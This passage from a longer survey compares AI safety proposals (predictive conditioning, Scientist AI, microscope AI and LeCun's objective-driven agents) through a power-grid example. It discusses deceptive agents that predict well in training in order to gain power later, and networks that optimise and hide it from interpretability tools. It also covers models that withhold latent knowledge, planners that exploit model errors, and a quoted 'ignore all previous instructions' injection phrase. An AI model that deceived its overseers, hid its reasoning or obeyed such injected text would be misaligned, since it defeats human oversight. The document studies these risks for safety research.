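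Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this kind of steering, because the model's predictions had no effect on the old text it learns from. For the same reason, pretraining doesn't train the model to ignore its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat how the model will generalise after release as an open question.

In Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues treat the release of a forecast as an intervention whose effects the Predictor can estimate, and they leave the choice of forecast to the Scaffold. A pretrained language model does not have separate components for these two tasks.

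Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of the counterfactual oracle, in which the prompt describes a world where people must ignore the model's output because of a random number generator's result. But other AI systems in that world might still anticipate the output and act on it, so Hubinger and colleagues would rather condition on a world with no powerful AI at all. Predicting the past is another option, since a prediction cannot change what has already happened. The controller can address her own influence more simply by asking for the log of a night on which the operator had already accepted the plan.

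Another danger is that the model might give some probability to its training data having come from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation, perhaps a future AI, could then change the model's predictions by changing what happens in the simulation. A better prompt wouldn't help, because the same prompt could appear in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues want a model that represents its data as the product of one physical process, and they expect that checking for this will require tools for looking inside the network.

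### Predicting text and predicting truth

Even without these dangers, the model predicts what a document will say, while the controller wants to know what is true. Let X be the claim that the neighbouring region can export power at full capacity all night, and suppose it has a probability of 0.3. The region's operator publishes a bulletin reporting X with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.5 if it is false. The probability that the bulletin reports X is

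0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

Once it has done so, the probability of X is

(0.3 × 0.9) / 0.62 ≈ 0.435

Pretraining scores a language model on the probability it assigns to text, but users would ask Scientist AI for the probability that a statement is true. For example, the bulletin will probably report full exports, but if it does, the report is more likely to be false than true.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because a good text predictor also needs the second number. Suppose another source is just as reliable and makes its report independently. After the first bulletin, the probability that this source will also report X is

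0.435 × 0.9 + 0.565 × 0.5 ≈ 0.674

A model that hadn't updated its estimate of X would still predict 0.62 and would score worse over many such cases. Training on text therefore rewards a model for internally estimating the truth wherever the truth affects what people write later.

The controller can also ask about a document that follows the truth closely. Suppose the grid publishes its metered imports every morning, and this record is right 99 percent of the time. After the bulletin, the probability that the record will show full imports all night is about 0.437, almost the same as the probability of X. Predictive conditioning can therefore come close to Scientist AI on questions whose answers somebody will later measure and publish. The two differ much more on questions that no reliable record will ever settle. Safety often depends on such questions, for example whether a contractor falsified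 a generator test or whether an AI planner has a hidden goal.

Scientist AI still has part of this problem, because it too learns mostly from text. Suppose a system sees only the reports about exports. One theory is that X has a probability of 0.3 and sources report it at the rates above. Another is that X has a probability of 0.7 and sources report it 50 percent of the time when it is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false. Under both theories, the probability of a first report is 0.62 and the probability of a second, given the first, is 0.674, so no number of such reports can distinguish them. But after the first report, the probability of X is 0.435 under the first theory and 0.565 under the second.

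The reports alone can't settle which theory is right, but metered imports from earlier nights would, and so would a strong prior that sources report true claims more often than false ones. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer's latent statements to give the Predictor practice in every field, and on measurements and proofs to help give factual sentences their meaning. This seems plausible for electricity imports, but less so for people's motives, which nobody can measure directly.

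Scientist AI's main advantage here is that it represents the truth of X explicitly and lets the user ask about it. A text predictor may contain an equally good estimate, but the user has to elicit it with a well-chosen document. Contextualization should also make instructions hidden in text less effective. In LawZero's example, Scientist AI would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words.

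Hubinger and colleagues suggest date and web address labels, which are a step towards contextualization, but a model trained with them would still be scored on how well it predicts text. They report no test results for the labels, nor do Bengio and colleagues for contextualization.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) tests the related idea of training a model on what happened instead of what people wrote. The researchers trained the model by scoring its forecasts against real outcomes, then tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. They report that it was more accurate and better calibrated than models that relied on prompting or repeated sampling alone, including much larger ones. The method works only for questions whose answers someone can eventually check. If people acted on the forecasts before the outcomes were known, the training could also reward the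 model for steering events, which consequence-invariance forbids.

### Whether the model is still a predictor

All of this assumes that the network is a predictor. An agent could also predict well during training in order to gain power later. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is less likely to produce such an agent than most other training, because prediction is a simple goal. Once a network has a good model of the world, the goal of predicting the next piece of text takes very little extra description, while the goal of satisfying human preferences takes a lot. A deceptive agent with a simple goal of its own therefore has less of a simplicity advantage over a predictor than over a system with complicated human values. This argument is about which kinds of network training tends to find, and Hubinger and colleagues would still want to check by inspecting the network's internals.

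Later training makes it harder to defend the assumption that the model is a predictor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the result is still a predictor, with a built-in condition such as "a very helpful assistant wrote this". Training may instead have turned it into an agent that pursues reward, in which case careful prompting would no longer make it safe.

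The mathematical case for a built-in condition applies when developers also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. The ideal result is then

new probability ∝ pretrained probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If β is 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about seven times more likely relative to its rivals. As β approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward survive.

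Real training doesn't match this ideal very well, since models often settle on one kind of well-rewarded answer where the formula would preserve variety. Even if the formula held, the rewards might not determine the condition, because "a helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same ratings.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that developers spent the vast majority of their computing power on pretraining, and guessed that later training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Since then, reinforcement learning has become much more important in building leading models. Developers now use it to train models to reason at length and complete tasks with many steps, rewarding the final result. Such training is much further from predicting a document than the training Hubinger and colleagues mainly discussed.

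Calibration partly measures what later training changes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answered immediately. Later training could break this calibration, and so could letting a pretrained model reason before answering a mathematics question. The second effect is a difficulty for a proposal that expects to need long reasoning.

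*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average, but also raised calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 13.1 percent. Adding the usual chat format brought the total increase in calibration error to 15.8 percent. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found that several open models were overconfident after instruction training.

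The way developers score models may be part of the explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting doubt earns nothing. Training for high scores under this rule encourages confident guesses.

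Lost calibration can be restored, at least in some models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored the calibration of a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that even reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward comes from the model's own confidence.

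These results are encouraging for getting honest probabilities, but they don't show that the repaired model is a pure predictor again, because an agent could also give calibrated answers, especially if its training rewarded them. The safety argument from 2023 therefore applies most clearly to models that have only been pretrained, and the systems people now use have had much more training than that.

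### How well language models forecast

The usual measure of forecasting is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In late 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, while the best human forecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a specialised forecasting system and claimed that it was already indistinguishable from those forecasters.

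Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested more recent models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posing 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 on subjects such as economic statistics, drug approvals and the weather. The models could search news and web pages, but only material that the researchers' system judged to have been public by that date. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.17, roughly 31 percent better than always answering 50 percent. Its calibration error was 0.058, compared with 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was almost as accurate.

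On the 54 questions that also had a betting market, six of the eight models did about as well as the market when they could search, but all eight did worse than the market when they could not. Recent systems can therefore be useful forecasters even though they are no longer pure predictors, but much of their success depends on fresh evidence.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a less favorable comparison for language models on 4,974 questions. The best language model alone scored 0.0946, worse than the 0.0757 of an existing external forecast (lower is better). A combination of model and external forecasts scored 0.0732, only slightly better than the external forecast alone.

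These scores are far lower than those from Wang and colleagues, but the two sets are not comparable because the questions were different. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low Brier score may show only that a forecaster knows how often such events happen. If a hospital outage happens on one night in 1,000, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent every night gets a nearly perfect score of about 0.001 without ever distinguishing a dangerous night from a safe one.

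The mistakes that Wang and colleagues found are more informative for the grid than the average scores. Some models gave more weight to a specific rumour on social media than to a newer official statement. Others applied a correct fact to the wrong case. When every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, searching only retrieved forecasts with the same error, and the models treated the few forecasts that differed as unlikely extremes.

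Clear records of who said what might help with the rumour. They would help less with the film, unless the system had learned that film forecasters tend to make the same mistakes as one another. If every published assessment of the winter night left out the gas shortage, a language model and Scientist AI would both start from that mistaken consensus.

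## Microscope AI: reading knowledge out of a trained network

Even if every published assessment leaves out the gas shortage, the grid's measurements may contain traces of one. Perhaps several stations on the same pipeline lost output together on a cold night years ago, and nobody connected the events. A neural network trained to predict those measurements could pick up the connection before any engineer does. Microscope AI is a proposal for extracting such knowledge without letting the network act. Developers train a network only to predict and never deploy it. Researchers then use interpretability tools to study what its parts represent, and people decide what to do with the findings.

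The idea comes from Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Evan Hubinger wrote it up in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah complained that AI safety researchers had accepted too easily that somebody has to build agents. Hubinger, who later co-wrote the case for predictive conditioning, examined the weaknesses of microscope AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

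### Looking inside instead of asking

Olah uses Google Translate to explain the difference between a microscope and an oracle. An oracle is like the ordinary service, where you type a sentence and get a translation. A microscope would be an interface to everything the network has learned about languages, so a linguist could use it to study grammar without translating anything.

Microscope AI avoids the main danger of predictive conditioning, which is that anyone reading a model's output has to worry about which author the model was imitating. Researchers using a microscope don't read text from the network, so an author it might imitate has no easy way to persuade them. They depend on their tools instead, and have to trust that the tools accurately show what the network has learned.

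Hubinger would also use the tools to check that the network only models the world and doesn't optimise, that is, search for whatever best achieves some aim. If the tools found optimisation, the developers would stop. But he isn't sure that the two can be told apart, even in theory. For example, to predict what the neighbouring region's grid operator will do on a cold night, a network has to work out roughly what a competent operator would do, which is a search for good actions. Developers would have to rule out such questions, estimate the answers some other way, or show that this kind of search is harmless. In practice, a network might also start to optimise, and learn to hide it, before the tools were good enough to detect it.

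Olah himself thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, but he hopes that a group of developers with a strong lead could stay with them for a while. Hubinger thinks whether microscopes can compete depends on what people want advanced AI for. If they mostly want help with a small number of important decisions, such as how to run a company, it costs little to have a person make each one, and better knowledge may be all that person needs. Microscope AI is no use for fine motor control, or for decisions so numerous that nobody could pay people to make them. Running a grid involves both occasional decisions and very frequent ones. People can read a report and decide whether to keep the old gas units for another ten years, but they can't set the output of hundreds of generators every fifteen minutes that way.

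### Why the rules may be shorter than the skill

Unlike microscope AI, Scientist AI is meant to state its theories from the start, so that nobody has to extract them from a trained network. The general argument for this design, which also appears in the guaranteed safe AI paper, is that the rules of a domain can often be described much more briefly than the skill of using them.

For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but the network that plays it well is large. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of chess and geometry. In geometry, Euclid's axioms are far easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Bengio and colleagues add physics. Its basic equations take very few bits to state, but predicting a molecule's properties from them takes a large neural network or a simulation that needs a lot of computation.

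If this holds generally, a system needs only enough data to identify the rules. It can then generate its own practice cases and learn the skill from them, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. The rules are also the part that people can hope to read, so it would make sense to require a readable world model and accept an unreadable network for the skill.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with an alternative closer to microscope AI, in which engineers extract a readable policy from a trained network and prove properties of the policy directly, without a separate world model. They expect this to be harder in many domains because the policy is more complicated than a world model. But it might be easier where nobody can build a good world model, and they call the choice "ultimately an empirical question".

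The examples make the argument look stronger than it is. People invented the rules of Go and chess, and chose Euclid's axioms partly because they were few. The laws that govern current in a power line are also short, but a model of one grid must also include the rating of every line, the condition of every generator and the places where the gas pipelines tend to freeze. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about physics. Even with a perfect theory, you couldn't work out whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that you can't deduce from the theory. Somebody has to collect those facts, and they take a lot of space to write down.

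Short rules can also require too much computation to use. Bengio and colleagues explain that a system with limited computing power would not predict a large molecule's behaviour from the equations of quantum physics, even if it had them. It would favour the approximations of chemistry, and for larger systems those of biology, which are less general but require much less computation. So the theories that a user of Scientist AI reads would often be approximations for one field, and the user would need to know where they stop working.

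### When there is no short theory

In some fields, the best predictor found so far is a large network fitted directly to the data. Scientist AI's preference for short theories could be a handicap in those fields.

If each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, the posterior could favour the worse forecaster for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best short formula for electricity demand takes 200 bits to write down, and that a small neural network with 1,000 adjustable numbers of 16 bits each predicts demand better. The network's prior probability is then lower than the formula's by a factor of 2 to the power of 15,800. If the network makes each hourly reading about 7 percent more probable than the formula does, it gains 0.1 bit per reading and needs 158,000 readings, or about 18 years of data, to catch up. It would need less data if many settings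 of the network worked equally well, because their probabilities would add up.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the theory-writing network could put a small specialised predictor inside a theory, including its numerical parameters, but only as a last resort. The prior would favour first breaking the problem into many simple mechanisms, each with a few causes. An engineer could then see that demand depends on temperature, the day of the week and the number of heat pumps, even if she couldn't understand the formula that connects them. Bengio and colleagues claim that this approach would predict at least as well as a single large network and be much easier to interpret. That is plausible for demand, though still untested at scale.

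People are a harder case than heat pumps because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general artificial intelligence. The two approaches become more similar in such fields, because some of Scientist AI's stated theories would contain an opaque part, and an engineer would need interpretability tools like those microscope AI relies on to understand it.

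### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most encouraging experiment on extracting knowledge comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players did not already have. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, z. A concept is another list, v, and the product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find candidates, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before it moves, in which it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If some idea explains the choice, it should be more present along the chosen line than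 along a rejected one:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected), at every step of the line

Many lists satisfy this condition, and the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. For an idea that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. To test the method, the researchers applied a version of it to concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the inequality held on 99 percent of the test comparisons for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92 percent for a set of strategic themes, and only 76 percent for the features that the chess program Stockfish uses.

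To find advanced ideas, the researchers looked only at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered the candidates twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of a concept, and tested it on other examples. It learned much more from the concept examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

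The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, but in the late layer AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857. A concept passed only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

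Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were tested again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most strong players would continue with a rook capture on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

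Four players are a small sample, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a network can contain knowledge that experts lack but can learn.

It is less clear how far this carries over to the grid. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, and Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' talent for generalising, so nobody had to state the concepts as rules or develop a new vocabulary. An engineer asked to change a grid's safety rules needs a statement that other engineers can test, and the intuition of four experts wouldn't be enough. The method also depended on the moves that AlphaZero evaluated and rejected, and a network that only predicts has no such record. Finally, everyone already knew the rules of chess, so the grandmasters gained skill from the network, whereas the grid operator is missing a fact about how the world works.

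### A good predictor may not contain the law

Microscope AI can find a law in a network only if the network has learned one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training a network on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they recovered was nothing like that, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

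The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that each work well enough for some of the orbits. Because the test relied on further training, it can't rule out that the network contained something like Newton's law in a form the new task didn't use. Even so, the result is a warning for microscope AI. It also gives some support to people who want systems that state their theories, because a preference for short theories would push a system towards the single law, and ordinary training evidently didn't.

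Olah was more hopeful about what networks contain. He thought that with enough work people could turn a network back into something like readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to what the network does. He had also noticed that better image-recognition networks often had clearer concepts than weaker ones, and he expected this to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he thought the concepts might stay sharp but become increasingly alien to people. The chess experiment doesn't settle whether he was right about concepts beyond human level. Most of the candidates failed the teaching test, but many may have been accidents of a single position rather than deep ideas that nobody can follow.

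By 2025, interpretability tools could explain only part of what language models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing, which follows the steps from a model's input to its answer. They reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Another popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These tools can clearly find real structure, but they were still far from Olah's complete translation into code.

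### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Scientist AI could still need a microscope even though it gives its reasons in ordinary language, because Bengio and colleagues expect the network that answers questions to be opaque. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on quick intuitions about water that she may not be able to put into words. A user could keep asking for more detail about any step, but each new explanation would also come from an opaque network.

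In the 2026 design, the Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over the Explainer's statements. For the hospital's generators, doubt about whether the contractor had tested them under full load led to an estimated 10 percent chance of failure. If the Predictor gave 3 percent when asked directly, that answer would contradict the explanation, and training is supposed to penalise this kind of inconsistency.

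If the direct answer is also 10 percent, that doesn't prove the network based it on the load test. It might have used the age of the generators instead. The controller could check by adding to the question that the test did run under full load. The answer should then drop to 2 percent, the risk after such a test. If it stays near 10 percent, the direct answer doesn't depend on the stated reason.

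When the system averages over the statements, the user is in a better position, because the answer is calculated from them and she can repeat the calculation. Bengio and colleagues strongly emphasize this. But she can't see why the Predictor gives the full-load test a probability of 60 percent rather than 90, which would lower the generators' risk from 10 percent to 4. The premises are now unexplained instead of the conclusion. I think this is the design's real gain, though a modest one, because a controller can check a premise about one generator test with a phone call but can't do that with an unexplained 10 percent.

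An ordinary language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be sensible but wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Bengio and colleagues would train Scientist AI to give explanations whose statements fit together, which ordinary training doesn't require. But the school method is also coherent, so checking for coherence would not have exposed the error. Finding it required looking inside the network.

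### Eliciting latent knowledge

A network may also have information that its answers leave out or contradict. Getting the network to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021.

Suppose a network predicts the grid's sensor readings, and engineers also train it to answer questions about the grid, using past cases where they know the answers. It could learn to report the state of the grid as its own model represents it, or to report what an engineer would conclude from the readings. Both fit the training cases, and they differ only when the readings mislead people. Say a frozen sensor keeps showing normal gas pressure while the real pressure falls. The network may have inferred the fault from the output of nearby stations, because that helps it predict what comes next. If the controller asks whether the pressure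 is normal, a network that reports what its own model represents will answer "no", while one that reports what an engineer would conclude will answer "yes". Engineers who have never caught such a fault can't tell from the training scores which kind of answer the network has learned to give.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that safety needs only a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He imagines sorting a predictor's answers into "true", "false" and "unknown", depending on whether the probability is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. The predictor learns from statements that are certain to be true, such as proven theorems. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust its "true" and "false" answers, and the worst it can do is answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer.

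Future harm doesn't fit this scheme directly, since nobody can be certain today whether the hospital will lose power tonight. Bengio instead asks about the probability. "The posterior probability of a long outage is below 0.1 percent" is definitely true or false, even though the outage is uncertain. The controller can accept the plan if the system answers "true", and she keeps the usual reserve if it answers "false" or "unknown". Only a wrong "true" endangers the hospital, since an unnecessary "unknown" just makes the operator burn some extra fuel.

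The frozen sensor shows where this argument is weakest. Every statement treated as certain in the training data comes from a case that people could verify. A network that reports what careful engineers would conclude could get all of those right. In new cases, it would answer "unknown" where the engineers would be unsure, as Bengio expects, but "true" where they would be sure and wrong. Developers could add cases in which people were confident and a later measurement proved them wrong. Training would then penalize this way of answering, at least for the kinds of fault that somebody eventually discovered.

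When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that latent statements drift from their intended meaning, which he said he couldn't completely rule out. He suggested testing whether the system uses these statements the way an ordinary language model does. This would probably catch an odd meaning that only this system uses, but not a misunderstanding that both systems learned from the same text.

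None of this helps with beliefs that a network cannot put into words. To guard against an optimiser hidden in the network's weights, Bengio and colleagues rely instead on their safety theorem's premise that coordinated errors are rare.

The partial solution also needs a safe choice for the controller to fall back on. On most nights, the usual reserve is safe. On a night cold enough to threaten the gas supply, the system might answer "unknown" about the usual reserve too, leaving her to choose between two plans with no assurance about either. A system that withheld what it knew about the pipeline would then be dangerous even though it never told her anything false.

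### What the grid operator gets from each

Scientist AI could help the controller tonight by giving her a probability and a few statements supporting it. If one of those statements was that the cold may cut the gas supply to several stations at once, she could call the gas company before the old units shut down.

Microscope AI could help her at that hour only if researchers had done the work the summer before. They might train a network on ten winters of measurements and find a direction in its activity that peaks just before several stations lose output together. They could test it much as Schut and colleagues tested their chess concepts, by adding the signal to the operator's existing forecasting model and checking whether predictions improved for winters outside the training data. If they did, engineers could add the gas shortage to the grid model, where the controller, a verifier and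 Scientist AI could all use it.

Rare events make this difficult. Suppose the ten winters contain 50 very cold nights, and the stations failed together on two of them. A direction that peaks on two of the 50 nights at random has a 1 in 1,225 chance of peaking on exactly those two. The AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 dimensions. In a layer of that size, if each dimension peaked on two nights at random, about 13 would match the failures by chance. The measurements alone couldn't show which matches, if any, were meaningful. An engineer would have to look at a map and notice that the stations share a pipeline.

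## Objective-driven AI: a world model inside an agent

The basic idea of objective-driven AI is to give a world model to a program that searches for the best plan and carries it out. An engineer who discovers that several power stations share a pipeline can add this to the grid model and leave the controller to decide about the reserve, or she can give the improved model to such a program. LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out the idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper on building agents that learn, reason and plan. Bengio tries to keep goals out of the trained system, whereas LeCun builds the whole system around an objective and tries to make the objective safe.

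### Searching for the lowest cost

The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun describes in slides from April 2022 as the agent's "discomfort". An actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost, a short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

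The cost has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic that estimates the intrinsic costs that would come after the plan ends. Temple University slides on the paper label the intrinsic cost as hard-wired and the critic as trainable. Fixed safety costs would belong to the hard-wired part.

Given an observation x, the agent chooses actions a₀ to a_{T−1} to minimise

Σ [ IC(sₜ) + TC(sₜ) ], for t = 1 to T

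where s₀ = Enc(x) and sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

Enc is the perception module, Pred is the world model, IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. If the actor plans an eight-hour night hour by hour, T is 8. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module should be differentiable. The actor can then calculate how a small change to any action would change the total cost, and adjust the plan accordingly.

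The agent doesn't always plan. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a policy module chooses an action directly from the current state, much as an experienced driver brakes without thinking. This saves a lot of computing, but if the agent never predicts where an action leads, the safety cost functions can't rule it out in advance.

The world model predicts in an abstract space. A model that had to forecast every pixel of a video would use much of its capacity on details such as the movement of individual leaves, which are unpredictable and rarely matter. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to turn each observation into a list of numbers, and learns to predict the list for a missing or future part of the scene. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

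### A robot arm that plans

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, tested this part of the design. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding regions and having a network predict their encodings. According to *World Models*, the encoder then reached 77.3 percent accuracy on a test of recognising motions. On a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7, which roughly means that the right action was among its five best guesses 40 percent of the time.

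That model could fill in missing video but had no information about the effects of a robot's actions. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each clip lasted four seconds, and each action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The researchers did not use task labels or information about which attempts had succeeded. The network learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the frames and actions so far.

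To make the arm do something, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z is the encoding of the current camera image, P is the predicted encoding after T actions, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The planner draws random action sequences, keeps those that should end closest to the goal, draws new ones around them, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out only the first action before the planner looks again and starts over.

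This worked on real robot arms without task-specific training. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. Those rates are impressive for so little robot data, but far too low for running a power grid. LeCun has since left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that works on world models.

The experiment supports the claim that a learned abstract model can guide a planner. It doesn't test LeCun's claim about safety, because the formula contains only the distance to the goal picture. If someone's hand were between the gripper and the cup, hitting it would affect a plan's score only by changing the final image. Replanning after every action is also easier on a tabletop, because the planner can correct a wrong prediction about the arm at the next observation. If it shut down one of the old gas units by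 mistake, the unit would need six hours to restart.

### A model for a planner and a model for people

V-JEPA 2's world model and Scientist AI both learn from fixed data, and neither is rewarded for what its predictions cause, so they are more alike than the contrast between agents and non-agents suggests. V-JEPA 2 becomes an agent only when the planner starts to use its world model. Scientist AI's final output is probabilities, and people or explicit code decide what to do with them.

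A world model's form depends on its intended user. V-JEPA 2's abstract representation of an image is neither short nor readable. It has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or 360,448, which is more than the 196,608 colour values in the image. The model would be Level 1, a trained black-box simulator, on Dalrymple and colleagues' ladder of world models. A planner can work well with such a model, but the controller could not read a gas shortage out of it, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to name the shortage in a sentence and give its probability.

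### The winter plan as a sum of costs

An objective-driven planner would weigh fuel costs against the risk of an outage when choosing the winter plan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the usual reserve costs $100,000 for the night and the smaller reserve costs $60,000. The designers have set the cost of a long hospital outage at $100 million, so a 0.01 percent chance of one adds $10,000 to a plan's expected cost.

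| World model | Small reserve: risk and total cost | Usual reserve: risk and total cost | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.01%, $70,000 | 0.005%, $105,000 | Small reserve |
| Average over the three theories | 0.889%, $949,000 | 0.05%, $150,000 | Usual reserve |

Both rows use the same safety cost and differ only in the world model. With the first model, the planner shuts down the gas units even though it correctly minimises a cost that gives the hospital a high weight. A fixed cost therefore protects the hospital only from outages that the world model predicts.

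Even with the better model, a large enough saving can outweigh a cost of this kind. The smaller reserve adds 0.839 percentage points of risk, which the planner counts as a cost of $839,000. It would accept that risk for any larger saving, although the risk is far above the operator's limit of 0.1 percent. The designers could prevent this by making the cost so steep for risks above 0.1 percent that no saving could outweigh it. The planner would then need accurate probabilities close to the limit, where a small error changes the decision.

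### How a planner exploits errors in its model

A real planner would compare thousands of plans instead of two, which makes the model's errors more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 plans are all exactly as good as the usual one, but the model's estimate of each plan's saving has a random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. The plan that looks best would typically appear to save about $32,000 but actually save nothing. With ten plans the illusory saving would be about $15,000, and with a million it would be about $49,000. This happens without any intent to deceive, because the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which tends to have a large error in its favour.

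On the grid, the errors would be systematic. The records come from nights when operators kept plenty of reserve, so the model has little data on running with almost none. The model also predicts the largest savings there, so a cost-minimising search will move toward the region where the model is least reliable.

Averaging over theories is meant to reduce this effect, because a plan that looks cheap due to one model's mistake is less likely to win when the other models don't share that mistake. If the planner averages 16 models whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error falls from $10,000 to $2,500, and the best of 1,000 plans looks only about $8,000 better than it is. But models trained on the same records share mistakes. If half the variance of the error is common to all 16, the best plan still looks about $24,000 better than it is.

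An exact Bayesian average would do better than this. If the true theory is among those considered and the prior is sound, the posterior average is the best estimate for each plan, and it stays correct on average for the plan the planner picks, however many it compares. This is one of the strongest reasons to want the posterior that Scientist AI aims for. But a network only approximates the posterior, so a search can still pick a plan because of the network's errors. V-JEPA 2's planner lacks even this partial protection because it scores each series of actions by one predicted outcome, though LeCun's wider design allows a model to represent several possible futures.

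### Whether fixed costs keep an agent under control

LeCun has argued that objective-driven agents would be controllable and steerable because they can do nothing except minimise their objective. This design has two advantages over a system whose goals nobody specified. No prompt can delete a hard-wired term from the agent's cost function, whereas users can often talk a chatbot out of its rules because they are only tendencies learned in training. Engineers would also know where to put a safety rule and where to look for one.

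The problem is that the hard-wired term takes its input from trained neural networks. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is one. A term that penalises a dark hospital receives hundreds of thousands of numbers from these networks, and somebody has to work out which patterns in them mean that the hospital is dark. If the engineers train another network to recognise those patterns, the formula is still fixed, but what it penalises depends on training.

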